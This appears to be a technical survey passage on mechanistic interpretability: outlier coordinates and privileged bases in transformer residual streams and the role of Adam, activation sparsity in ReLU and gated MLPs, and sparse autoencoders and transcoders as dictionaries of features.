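In a 200-million-parameter model of width 1,280, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer, or 2 to 5 percent of the total, produced at least one outlier over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. An outlier here is a value whose absolute size is above 6. Kurtosis, which needs no cutoff, should be 3 if every feature has a random direction, but the model's residual stream was far above this. A kurtosis above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with the axes could themselves have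 Gaussian activations.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah first suspected that LayerNorm made the basis privileged, so they replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single learned scale for all coordinates. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers randomly rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted all its matrices to match. The loss barely changed from its baseline of 3.02, and by less than it did with different random starting weights. The trained model therefore doesn't rely on its particular coordinates.

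They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one, all layers used the same rotation, so they shared a basis with each other but not with the stream. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models reached about the same loss as the original and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. But in the model with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when they looked at the activations in the basis the layers used. With independent rotations, only small tails remained. A single layer thus has little effect, and large outliers seem to arise only when many layers work in the same basis.

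The remaining possible cause was Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Adam adjusts its step size separately for each stored weight, and the heavy tails had appeared in whichever basis the layers' weights were stored in. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah concluded only provisionally that Adam was responsible, because they had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

### How Adam depends on the basis

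Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If we rotate the coordinates, the gradient and the step rotate with them. The direction of Adam's step, however, depends on the coordinates, because Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each weight's gradient. For the gradient (3, 4), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates.

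Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient coordinate, which does not commute with a general rotation. Squaring does commute with reordering the coordinates, and it removes their signs, so Adam behaves the same when coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. In the matrix products that Singh studies, gradient descent and two other optimizers, Muon and Shampoo, follow equivalent paths from all rotated starting points, as does a version of Adam with one step size for all the weights.

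Singh also tested this inside attention, where a model's attention scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so two transformers can start with different matrices and compute the same function. The two stayed equivalent up to rounding when trained with gradient descent. With Adam, they separated at the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as two copies that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the relative distance between their matrix products was 56 percent. This shows that the basis Adam works in affects what a transformer learns, though the experiment didn't measure outliers in the residual stream.

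*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a rotation of the whole parameter space, which mixes weights from different layers. Rotations confined to single layers did less damage. These findings are compatible with the normal training of the rotated models in Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who rotated the activations that pass between layers and left each layer's weights in their usual coordinates.

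### Replacing the optimizer

Training the same model with two optimizers tests the Adam explanation directly. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, develops clear outlier coordinates under Adam, and its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rises above 100. Under gradient descent with momentum, the same architecture's excess kurtosis stays at about 0 throughout, so changing only the optimizer is enough to prevent outliers in this model. Gradient descent with momentum needs about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, which makes a comparison at equal loss practical only for a small model.

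In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a wider set of comparisons on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's adaptive steps but computes them in a different basis from that of the weights. In the table, lower perplexity means better prediction.

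| Optimizer | Normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One learned scale | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One learned scale | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | One learned scale | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | One learned scale | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One learned scale | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
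| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The two gradient-descent models trained for eight times as long as the others. OrthoAdam gives a kurtosis of 3 without the longer training, so it is cleaner evidence that Adam's usual basis contributes to the outliers. But the last two rows of Kaul and colleagues' results show that rotating the optimizer is not enough, because the outliers return even under OrthoAdam when each coordinate has a separate learned scale. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had already shown that removing these scales is not enough under Adam.

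All the models in the table also used modified attention that lets a head attend to nothing. In another comparison at 130 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues kept ordinary attention and changed only the optimizer. OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on tokens after the first, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first token. The extreme values on the first token thus depend heavily on attention, and the optimizer's basis doesn't account for them. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using both OrthoAdam and the modified attention lowered the kurtosis from 1,657 on the first token and 352 on the others to about 3 on all tokens.

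He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, attribute outlier features to an interaction between normalisation and optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight separately. They measured each coordinate's root-mean-square size over many inputs, then took the kurtosis of these sizes across coordinates, which is 1 when all coordinates are equally large. With the usual normalisation before each layer, a 125-million-parameter model had a kurtosis of 61.4 under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 5.1 under SOAP, which runs AdamW in a rotated basis that it updates during training. A model without the usual normalisation layers had a kurtosis of 12.0 under AdamW and 1.2 under SOAP. At 7 billion parameters, the average kurtosis was above 600 with the usual normalisation layers and below 10 without them.

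He and colleagues also tried a normalisation with no learned parameters, which treats every direction alike. It produced the highest kurtosis of the versions they compared. Since it can't determine which axes the outliers follow, it must be helping them grow along axes that something else selects. Together, these experiments support the claim that Adam is a main cause of axis-aligned outliers, but not that it produces them regardless of the architecture. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which follows the most extreme outliers through training, also attributes their alignment with the axes to the optimizer. In its account, these outliers arise by chance, grow because of weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), and consolidate through competition.

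### Outlier coordinates and arbitrary content directions

Massive activations, the most extreme outliers, can be a thousand to ten thousand times as large as a typical coordinate. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds them at coordinates 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2 and at 788, 1384 and 4062 in a Llama model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes such coordinates as fixed and largely independent of the input, which makes them poor candidates for features that vary with the text.

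Large, persistent coordinates may still be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that they control the size of the other coordinates through normalisation. Suppose 1,023 coordinates have size 1 and the last has size 320. The root mean square is then about 10, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates to about a tenth of their size. A long vector in any other direction could have the same effect, so the proposal explains why a large component might be useful but not why it lies along an axis. The open-weight model GPT-OSS has such coordinates even though it lacks massive activations.

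A network can have a few special coordinates and still represent everything else in arbitrary directions. Kaul and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of the residual stream, in which every coordinate has an independent Gaussian value and one fixed coordinate also has a large value added. With 1,024 coordinates and an outlier of 100, the kurtosis is about 840. Without that coordinate, it is about 3, and nothing distinguishes the remaining axes from any other directions. A single coordinate that carries little information about the input can therefore produce high kurtosis.

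*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) offers evidence about the other coordinates. It compares nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model of width 512, which differ only in their random starting point and training order. McCann looked for the rotation that best maps one model's residual stream onto another's. Without the rotation, an SAE trained on one model reconstructed the others' activations worse than a constant guess at most internal layers. After the rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

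These rotations looked random. The distance between a random rotation R of width d and the identity matrix I is about √(2d), because

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

and the trace tr(R), the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation. For d = 512 the prediction is 32.00, and McCann measured 31.99 on average. That number alone would not settle much. If every model put its features on the coordinate axes but in a different order, R would be a random reordering, whose typical distance from the identity is 31.97.

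A second measurement, the distance from R to the nearest reordering, distinguishes the two cases. It would be zero if R were itself a reordering, and about 22.6 if R also flipped half the signs. McCann found 29.6, and attributes the small drop from 32 to the search for the best match. The models' representations therefore differ by much more than the order and signs of their coordinates, and they can't all have the same features along their axes.

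This fits well with the outliers. McCann subtracted the average activation before looking for the rotation, which removes the constant part of any coordinate that is large on every input. Even without that step, a few shared outlier coordinates out of 512 would barely change the distance.

Still, one of McCann's other results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. SAEs trained separately on the different Pythia models had feature directions that matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. If the models differed by a random rotation, the best match for a typical direction among 4,096 others should have a cosine below 0.2. The rotation also left much of the behaviour of individual dictionary features unexplained, since even after it was applied, their activations in different models correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44. A result from a model with 70 million parameters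 also doesn't establish that the same holds for the largest current models.

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla argues the opposite, that individual coordinates of the residual stream carry content through their signs. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, Nalagatla identified the coordinates whose sign tended to differ between words in the category and other words. Counting sign agreements over these coordinates separated the categories with scores of 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single coordinate averaged only 0.77 to 0.84. In a search without predefined categories, a feature involved about 600 to 2,800 coordinates, depending on the model.

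A pattern over hundreds of coordinates is a direction spread across the basis, as one would expect if the axes were arbitrary. Sign agreement would also carry information in a randomly rotated basis, because the share of coordinates where two vectors have the same sign depends on the angle between them. Nalagatla's results show that features can be read without training a dictionary. They would show that the original axes are special for content only if the same method worked clearly better in those axes than after a random rotation.

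Guda uses "privileged" for directions that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Guda starts from the direction in the residual stream associated with the model's predicted token, and sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary between prompts. Scrambling the most variable ones changed the generated text after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 23 for a random set of directions. If we rotate the whole model, the prediction direction rotates with it, so a model can have directions that matter for its behaviour without having a privileged basis.

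### Whether features lie along the axes

Calling a basis "privileged" can mean that the architecture singles out its axes, that training gives activations distinctive statistics along them, or that underlying features lie along them. Only the third would make a short list of active neurons easy to interpret, and neither of the first two guarantees the third.

In a small ReLU layer, for example, the axes can be special while every feature lies off them. Suppose two features have strengths f₁ and f₂ that are never negative, and the layer stores them along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The ReLU's inputs are then never negative, so it leaves them unchanged, and the next matrix can recover both strengths exactly. At strength 1, the first feature alone produces activations of (0.6, 0.8), and the second alone produces (0.8, 0.6). Both neurons are on in each case, so neither represents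 a single feature. The outlier coordinates of the residual stream raise the converse problem, since they clearly mark certain axes without showing that any changing feature of the input lies along them.

An elementwise activation function may nevertheless encourage features to move towards the axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on small image autoencoders, which compress their input and then rebuild it. Bird designed activation functions that act along a chosen set of directions instead of the usual axes, and trained with gradient descent to avoid Adam's bias towards the axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions. To see where the activation vectors pointed, Bird swept a cone through the planes spanned by pairs of these directions and counted the vectors inside it.

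After training, the number of vectors inside the cone rose whenever the cone passed a chosen direction, a pattern that was absent before training. The vectors did not gather around the standard axes when the activation function used other directions, so the activation function caused the alignment. The peaks included around 90 percent of the data in some planes but almost none in many others.

A second study asked whether the clusters would disappear if no direction were special. For Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, the comparison was between the usual tanh function, applied to each coordinate, and a version that changes only the vector's length:

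f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖

The usual tanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, and the version that changes only a vector's length both turn (1, 0) into about (0.76, 0). The usual version turns (1, 1) into about (0.76, 0.76), while the other turns it into about (0.63, 0.63). The autoencoders' representations tended to form separate clusters around the axes with the usual tanh, but stayed continuous with the other version. Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero, gave similar results. In preliminary tests, stronger clustering also came with higher reconstruction error.

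Both studies support the claim that the activation function affects how activations are arranged, at least in small networks. A cluster near an axis doesn't necessarily represent a single feature, because it can mix several kinds of input. When Bird looked separately at images from recognisable categories, some neurons responded to a single category. But Elhage and colleagues found that features in their small ReLU networks often didn't line up with a privileged basis, especially when the inputs were sparse enough for superposition to be useful.

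## Sparsity counted in neurons

In a ReLU network, a neuron is active on a token if its activation is above zero and inactive if it is exactly zero, so counting active neurons needs no cutoff. For an MLP layer with n neurons and hidden activation vector h, the share of active neurons is L0(h)/n, averaged over tokens. The layer's sparsity is one minus that share.

### Exact zeros in ReLU networks

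Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted active neurons in T5, a language model, and ViT, an image classifier. On average, 3.0 percent of the entries of h were nonzero in T5-Base and 6.3 percent in ViT-B16, or about 92 and 194 of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Before training, about 50 percent are nonzero, because random weights make a neuron's input as likely to be negative as positive. The additional sparsity appeared during training, although the training objective didn't reward it. ViT normally uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so Li, You and colleagues replaced it with ReLU to get exact zeros. Accuracy fell only from 47.78 to 47.58 percent.

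Larger models had a smaller share of their neurons active. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1 percent of their neurons active, and no layer of the shallower versions was that sparse. Widening the layers lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised the number of active neurons (L0).

Some recent language models still produce exact zeros because they use squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and sets the rest to zero. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.73 percent of the hidden activations in Nemotron-H-8B were zero.

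A model may need most of its neurons even if only a small share are active on each token. In the first layer of a trained T5, Li and colleagues found that about 93.5 percent of the neurons were active on less than a tenth of the tokens, but every neuron was active on some. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) compares the share of neurons used per token with the share used over a batch of 8,192 tokens, in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. The first layer used 4.1 percent of its neurons on an average token and 13.3 percent over a batch. The last layer used only 3.0 percent per token, but 95.6 percent over a batch.

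Wild and Anderson also tested whether neurons that stayed off for a whole batch were dispensable. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they permanently switched off all such neurons, about 30 percent of the total, and found no statistical difference in accuracy over the rest of training. Performance collapsed when they switched off the same fraction at random. Staying off for thousands of tokens, unlike being off for one, is therefore good evidence that a neuron is dispensable.

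### Sparsity from random data

Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity reflects structure in the data, with each neuron standing for something that only some inputs contain. They trained ViT on data with the structure removed. When they replaced every label with a random one, fewer than 10 percent of neurons in each layer were active. The same was true when they replaced every image with random pixels. In a third experiment, they used random images and labels and never repeated an example, so there was nothing to memorise either. Some middle layers became denser, with roughly 10 to 20 percent of neurons active, but this was still far below the initial 50 percent.

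Small two-layer networks trained on an endless supply of random images with ten random labels never did better than chance, yet the share of active neurons fell close to zero. Some of the sparsest networks in these experiments had thus learned nothing about their inputs. A low count of active neurons is therefore not evidence that the neurons have meanings, although these results don't show that the neurons of an ordinary language model are meaningless.

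Li and colleagues suggest that the training process itself turns neurons off. Suppose a network's output is the sum of its last-layer activations ReLU(pⱼ), each multiplied by an output vector vⱼ, and that the loss is half the squared distance from a target y. For an active neuron i, the gradient is

∂L/∂pᵢ = Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ)(vⱼ · vᵢ) − vᵢ · y

At the start of training, the output vectors are random with mean zero, and they are independent of each other and of the target. Every term therefore averages to zero except the one with j = i, which averages to pᵢ times the mean squared length of vᵢ. This average is positive, so gradient descent lowers pᵢ on average.

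For example, take a single neuron with p = 2, a target of 3 and an output weight that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The gradient is −1 if the weight is 1, which would raise p, and 5 if the weight is −1, which would lower p much more strongly. The average gradient is 2, so training lowers p on average. An active neuron with random output weights adds noise to the output, and lowering its activation reduces the expected error. Once p is below zero, ReLU blocks the gradient, so that input no longer pushes the neuron up or down.

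The argument fails after the first update, because the output vectors then depend on the targets. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, point out that it also covers only the last layer. Their own explanation, which applies to deep networks throughout training, is that training tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. A ReLU neuron that is off contributes to flatness, since a small change to its input weights leaves it off. Peng and colleagues derive an equation in which the share of active neurons equals a measure of sharpness divided by the product of the squared size of the layer's input and the squared size of the gradients at its activations. They observed that this ratio falls during training, but the equation doesn't explain why, so the theory is incomplete.

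### Gated models have almost no zeros

In a gated layer, the gate's activation function is usually Swish, also called SiLU, or GELU:

SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), GELU(g) = g Φ(g)

Here Φ(g) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below g. Ignoring rounding, both functions are zero only at g = 0, so nearly every neuron in a gated model counts as active on every token under the definition used for ReLU.

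*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (Ge, 2026) measured both kinds of neuron in one mixture-of-experts model, which splits most of its MLP layers into many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each expert had a squared-ReLU part and a SwiGLU part that received the same input. In the squared-ReLU part, 85.75 percent of activations were exactly zero, compared with about one in 85 million (0.00000118 percent) in the SwiGLU part.

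Peng and colleagues propose counting the neurons at which the activation function has a nonzero slope. For ReLU, this gives the usual count. For SiLU and GELU, it excludes few neurons because each function has a slope of exactly zero at only one point.

### The top-p rule

Many activations in gated models are nevertheless very small. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity at that p is the fraction of entries set to zero.

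A layer with eight neurons might have activations of magnitude 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. None is zero, so by the ReLU definition the sparsity is 0 percent. The magnitudes add up to 16. For p = 0.75, the kept entries must add up to at least 12, so the rule keeps the 8 and the 4, and the sparsity is 75 percent. For p = 0.9, they must add up to at least 14.4. The three largest add up to only 14, so the rule keeps four entries and the sparsity is 50 percent. For p = 0.99, it keeps seven and the sparsity is 12.5 percent. The sparsity of the same vector therefore depends on the definition used and on the choice of p.

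Unlike a fixed cutoff, top-p keeps the same neurons if all the activations double. But it still depends on the arbitrary scale of each SwiGLU neuron. If we rescale the fifth neuron so that its activation rises from 0.5 to 20 while the layer's output stays the same, top-p with p = 0.75 keeps the 20 and the 8 and drops the 4.

Szatkowski and colleagues compared top-p with keeping a fixed number of entries and found very similar trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy. A third rule, which keeps every entry above some fraction of the largest, did worse in some settings.

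### Critical sparsity

To choose p, Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99 percent of its original performance. They applied top-p with the same p in every layer and averaged the results over nine tests. They also repeated the procedure at other places in the MLP layer. The table gives critical sparsity in percent for the pretrained models.

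| Model | Neurons, h | Gate, σ(W_gate x) | Up-projection, W_up x | Layer input, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 |
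| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 46.5 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.5 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.2 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.7 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

In every model, the neurons tolerate more sparsity than the other three places. Their critical sparsity rises steadily with size in the Gemma and Llama models. In the Qwen models it rises overall but not steadily, and the 3B model tolerates more than the 7B. Instruction tuning raises the critical sparsity of the neurons in Gemma 3 27B from 74.1 to 84.1 percent.

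These figures need a baseline. The last column shows that models can also lose 28 to 54 percent of the coordinates of the layer input, which is the normalised residual stream, although the architecture doesn't single out its axes. Even in a vector of pure Gaussian noise, the smallest half of the coordinates by magnitude accounts for only about 7 percent of the squared length. A critical sparsity of 50 percent is therefore weak evidence that the neurons are special.

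Results at higher sparsity are more informative. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped the smallest 70 percent of neuron activations in a range of gated models, and perplexity rose by less than 3 percent in most of them. They found that the activations resemble a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked around zero than a Gaussian. The smallest 70 percent of entries account for about 12 percent of the squared length under a Laplace distribution, compared with about 22 percent under a Gaussian.

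Many neurons still remain active. Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 layers, and at critical sparsity it uses about 5,600 per layer, or some 345,000 in total, for each token. A typical T5-Base layer has far fewer active neurons, at 92.

### Larger models and longer answers

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, extended such measurements to six mixture-of-experts models with up to 397 billion parameters. The highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 95 percent of its performance ranged from 26.5 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model to 89.3 percent for the largest. Szatkowski and colleagues used a stricter threshold, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

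Their results also show that the share of neurons a model can lose depends heavily on the task. Qwen3.5-35B scored 61.5 percent on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and 59.8 percent after 95 percent of the neurons were removed from the experts selected for each token. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out solutions to maths problems, removing 30 percent of the neurons lowered its score from 90.6 to 84.5 percent, and removing 60 percent lowered it to 76.0. The nine tests behind the critical sparsity table use multiple-choice questions or short answers, so the table may overstate how many neurons a model can lose when it writes at length.

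Park and colleagues ran the full model's GSM8K answers through the version without 95 percent of those neurons and compared the two models' predictions at every token. The 5 percent of tokens where the predictions differed most accounted for 55 percent of the total difference. When a small trained network set the cutoff separately for each token and expert, the GSM8K score recovered to 89.8 percent at an average sparsity of 92.8 percent. A single sparsity percentage for a whole model therefore doesn't show the large differences between tokens.

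### Zero, small and removable

"Most neurons are inactive" can thus mean three different things.

| Property of an activation | How to check it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | Read the activation | The activation function |
| Small | Compare it with a cutoff or with the other activations | The cutoff and the scale of each neuron |
| Removable | Set it to zero and run the model again | The task, the acceptable loss and what else is missing |

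An activation of exactly zero can always be removed, because it adds nothing to the layer's output, but removable activations aren't always zero. Ge also trained an ordinary SwiGLU model of the same size, with 576 neurons per expert. Keeping only the 288 largest activations in each expert raised perplexity from 13.970 to 14.020. Half of the activations could therefore be removed with almost no increase in perplexity, even though SwiGLU produces practically no zeros. Keeping only 115 raised perplexity to 14.963.

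The size of an activation doesn't by itself determine whether it can be removed. Small activations can add up. A thousand neurons with activations of 0.01 and the same output column together contribute ten times that column, twice as much as one neuron with the same column and an activation of 5. If two neurons both have an activation of 5 and their output columns are opposites, their contributions cancel, and removing both doesn't change the output. Removing only one would change it a great deal, so whether an activation is removable can depend on which others remain.

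### Skipping computation

If only s of a layer's n neurons are nonzero, the down-projection needs only a fraction s/n of its usual multiplications. In T5-Base, where 3.0 percent of neurons are nonzero, 97 percent of the multiplications can be skipped without changing the output. Exact zeros also save memory during training, when activations have to be stored for the backward pass. Zhu and colleagues store only the nonzero values and a map of their positions, which reduced memory per token by about 30 percent in Nemotron-H without altering any value. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) increases sparsity by penalising activations during training, which left an average of fewer than 30 nonzero neurons per layer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

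Gated models are harder to speed up by skipping small activations, because finding those activations normally requires computing the gate and the up-projection first, which is about two thirds of the layer's work. Liu and colleagues use a low-precision copy of the weights to estimate how the activations rank by size, then compute only the selected neurons exactly. At 70 percent sparsity, this made text generation up to 1.99 times as fast.

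None of these savings depends on what the neurons represent. A neuron that is active on 3 percent of tokens may respond to a single kind of input, such as French text, or to ten unrelated kinds that each make up 0.3 percent of the data. Either way, it adds the same amount to the average L0, and a computer can skip it on the other 97 percent of tokens. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to examine the inputs that activate the neuron and test how changing its activation affects the model's output.

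## Sparsity counted in dictionary features

To count active dictionary features, researchers first have to train a dictionary. They run text through a trained model with its weights frozen and record each token's activation vector at one place in one layer. They then train an SAE to reconstruct these vectors.

### Training the dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector a into a code z, and a decoder, which turns the code into an approximation â:

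z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc), â = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc has one row per dictionary feature, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The learned constants b_enc and b_dec shift the values. Training adjusts all four to minimise the average of

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 norm of the code multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Training keeps each direction at length one, because otherwise halving every activation and doubling every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

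In the earlier example with the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8), the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) for the vector (3, 4) have L1 norms of 7 and 5, so the penalty is smaller for the sparser one. The penalty also reduces the remaining activation. A code (0, 0, s) has a loss of (5 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activation is 4.5 instead of 5, so the rebuilt vector is too short.

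Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)), L = ‖a − â‖²

BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5 for three features. TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 4.5 both give (0, 0, 5). Subtracting 4.5 from each value and then applying a plain ReLU also turns off the first two features, but it reduces the third to 0.5.

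The best-known early example is *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained L1-penalized SAEs on 8 billion of the layer's hidden activation vectors and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight per neuron. To see how much the dictionary captured, they replaced the activations with their reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. This raised the loss 21 percent as much as setting all the MLP's activations to zero did, so the features recovered 79 percent of the MLP's contribution. A run with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent.

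Bricken and colleagues had tried classical dictionary-learning methods, which search for each vector's sparse code step by step. They preferred the SAE partly because its encoder is weaker, about as simple as an MLP layer. A more powerful search might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot access.

During training, some features often stop activating and then receive no gradient. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90 percent of the features in a very wide dictionary can die this way without countermeasures, and a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet had only about 12 million live ones. A dictionary's nominal width can therefore overstate the number of features in use.

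### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but its encoder receives an MLP layer's input x and its target is the layer's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Its encoder rows therefore describe directions in the layer's input and its decoder columns describe directions in the output. This makes connections between layers easier to trace. If feature i of one transcoder has activation zᵢ and direction dᵢ, and feature j of a later transcoder has the encoder row uⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j's value before the nonlinearity is

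zᵢ (dᵢ · uⱼ)

The dot product can be computed from the weights, so only zᵢ changes with the input. Between two SAEs on either side of an MLP, the connection passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so its strength also changes with the input. But the formula describes the transcoder, and it applies to the model only as far as the transcoder's predictions are accurate. Studies disagree on how that accuracy compares with an SAE's. Shi and colleagues report that the study introducing transcoders for this purpose found them as good as SAEs or better on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, while Google's Gemma Scope project found them worse on all six layers it compared in Gemma 2 2B.

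### What a low L0 means in a dictionary

A TopK SAE with k = 32 has at most 32 active features per token, whatever vectors it receives. The researcher chooses this limit, so a low L0 is not a discovery about the model. Researchers can still learn about the model from how accurately so few features reconstruct the vector and whether those features are interpretable.

Real activations suit sparse codes better than noise does. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with k = 32 on the residual streams of Pythia models. In one control, they fed the model fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding. The codes were as sparse as before, but the SAEs often explained far less of the variance. Widening the dictionary also helps much less on noise. In an OpenAI study that Shi and colleagues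 describe, the error scaled as dictionary width to the power −0.26 for GPT-2 activations and −0.04 for Gaussian data of the same dimension. Leaving aside any constant term, doubling the width cuts the error by about 16 percent for the activations and 3 percent for the Gaussian data.

The code also has its own privileged basis, because the encoder's ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, as in an MLP. The L1 penalty depends on the basis too, since rotating the code (5, 0) into (3, 4) raises its L1 norm from 5 to 7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that fixing the length of the directions also removes the freedom to rescale each feature. Dictionary features are thus the neurons of a second network, not computed by the original model, and L0 in a dictionary counts how many of them are active.

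A dictionary doesn't need a privileged basis in the model. Suppose we rotate the residual stream by a matrix R, so that a becomes Ra. If we replace W_enc with W_enc R⁻¹, W_dec with R W_dec, and b_dec with R b_dec, the code z and the length of the reconstruction error stay the same. Training with Adam might arrive at a different dictionary after the rotation, but every code that was available before is still available. The number of large coordinates in the residual stream, however, can change under rotation.

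Researchers can therefore train dictionaries on parts of the model that have no neurons to count. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained them on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at every layer of two Qwen3 models. In the smaller model, they compared codes with about 80 and 160 active features. The larger number barely improved the share of variance explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, which suggests that small errors in the vector can substantially affect later layers.

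### What dictionaries leave out

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fit of the unexplained share of variance U to the dictionary's width D:

U = 0.186 + 2.708 D^(−0.317)

This gives 31 percent unexplained for 16,384 features and 22 percent for about a million. An unlimited dictionary would still leave 18.6 percent unexplained, although that figure extrapolates far beyond the widths anyone measured. Some of the error is systematic. A linear regression on the original activation vector predicts the size of the error well, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, and larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

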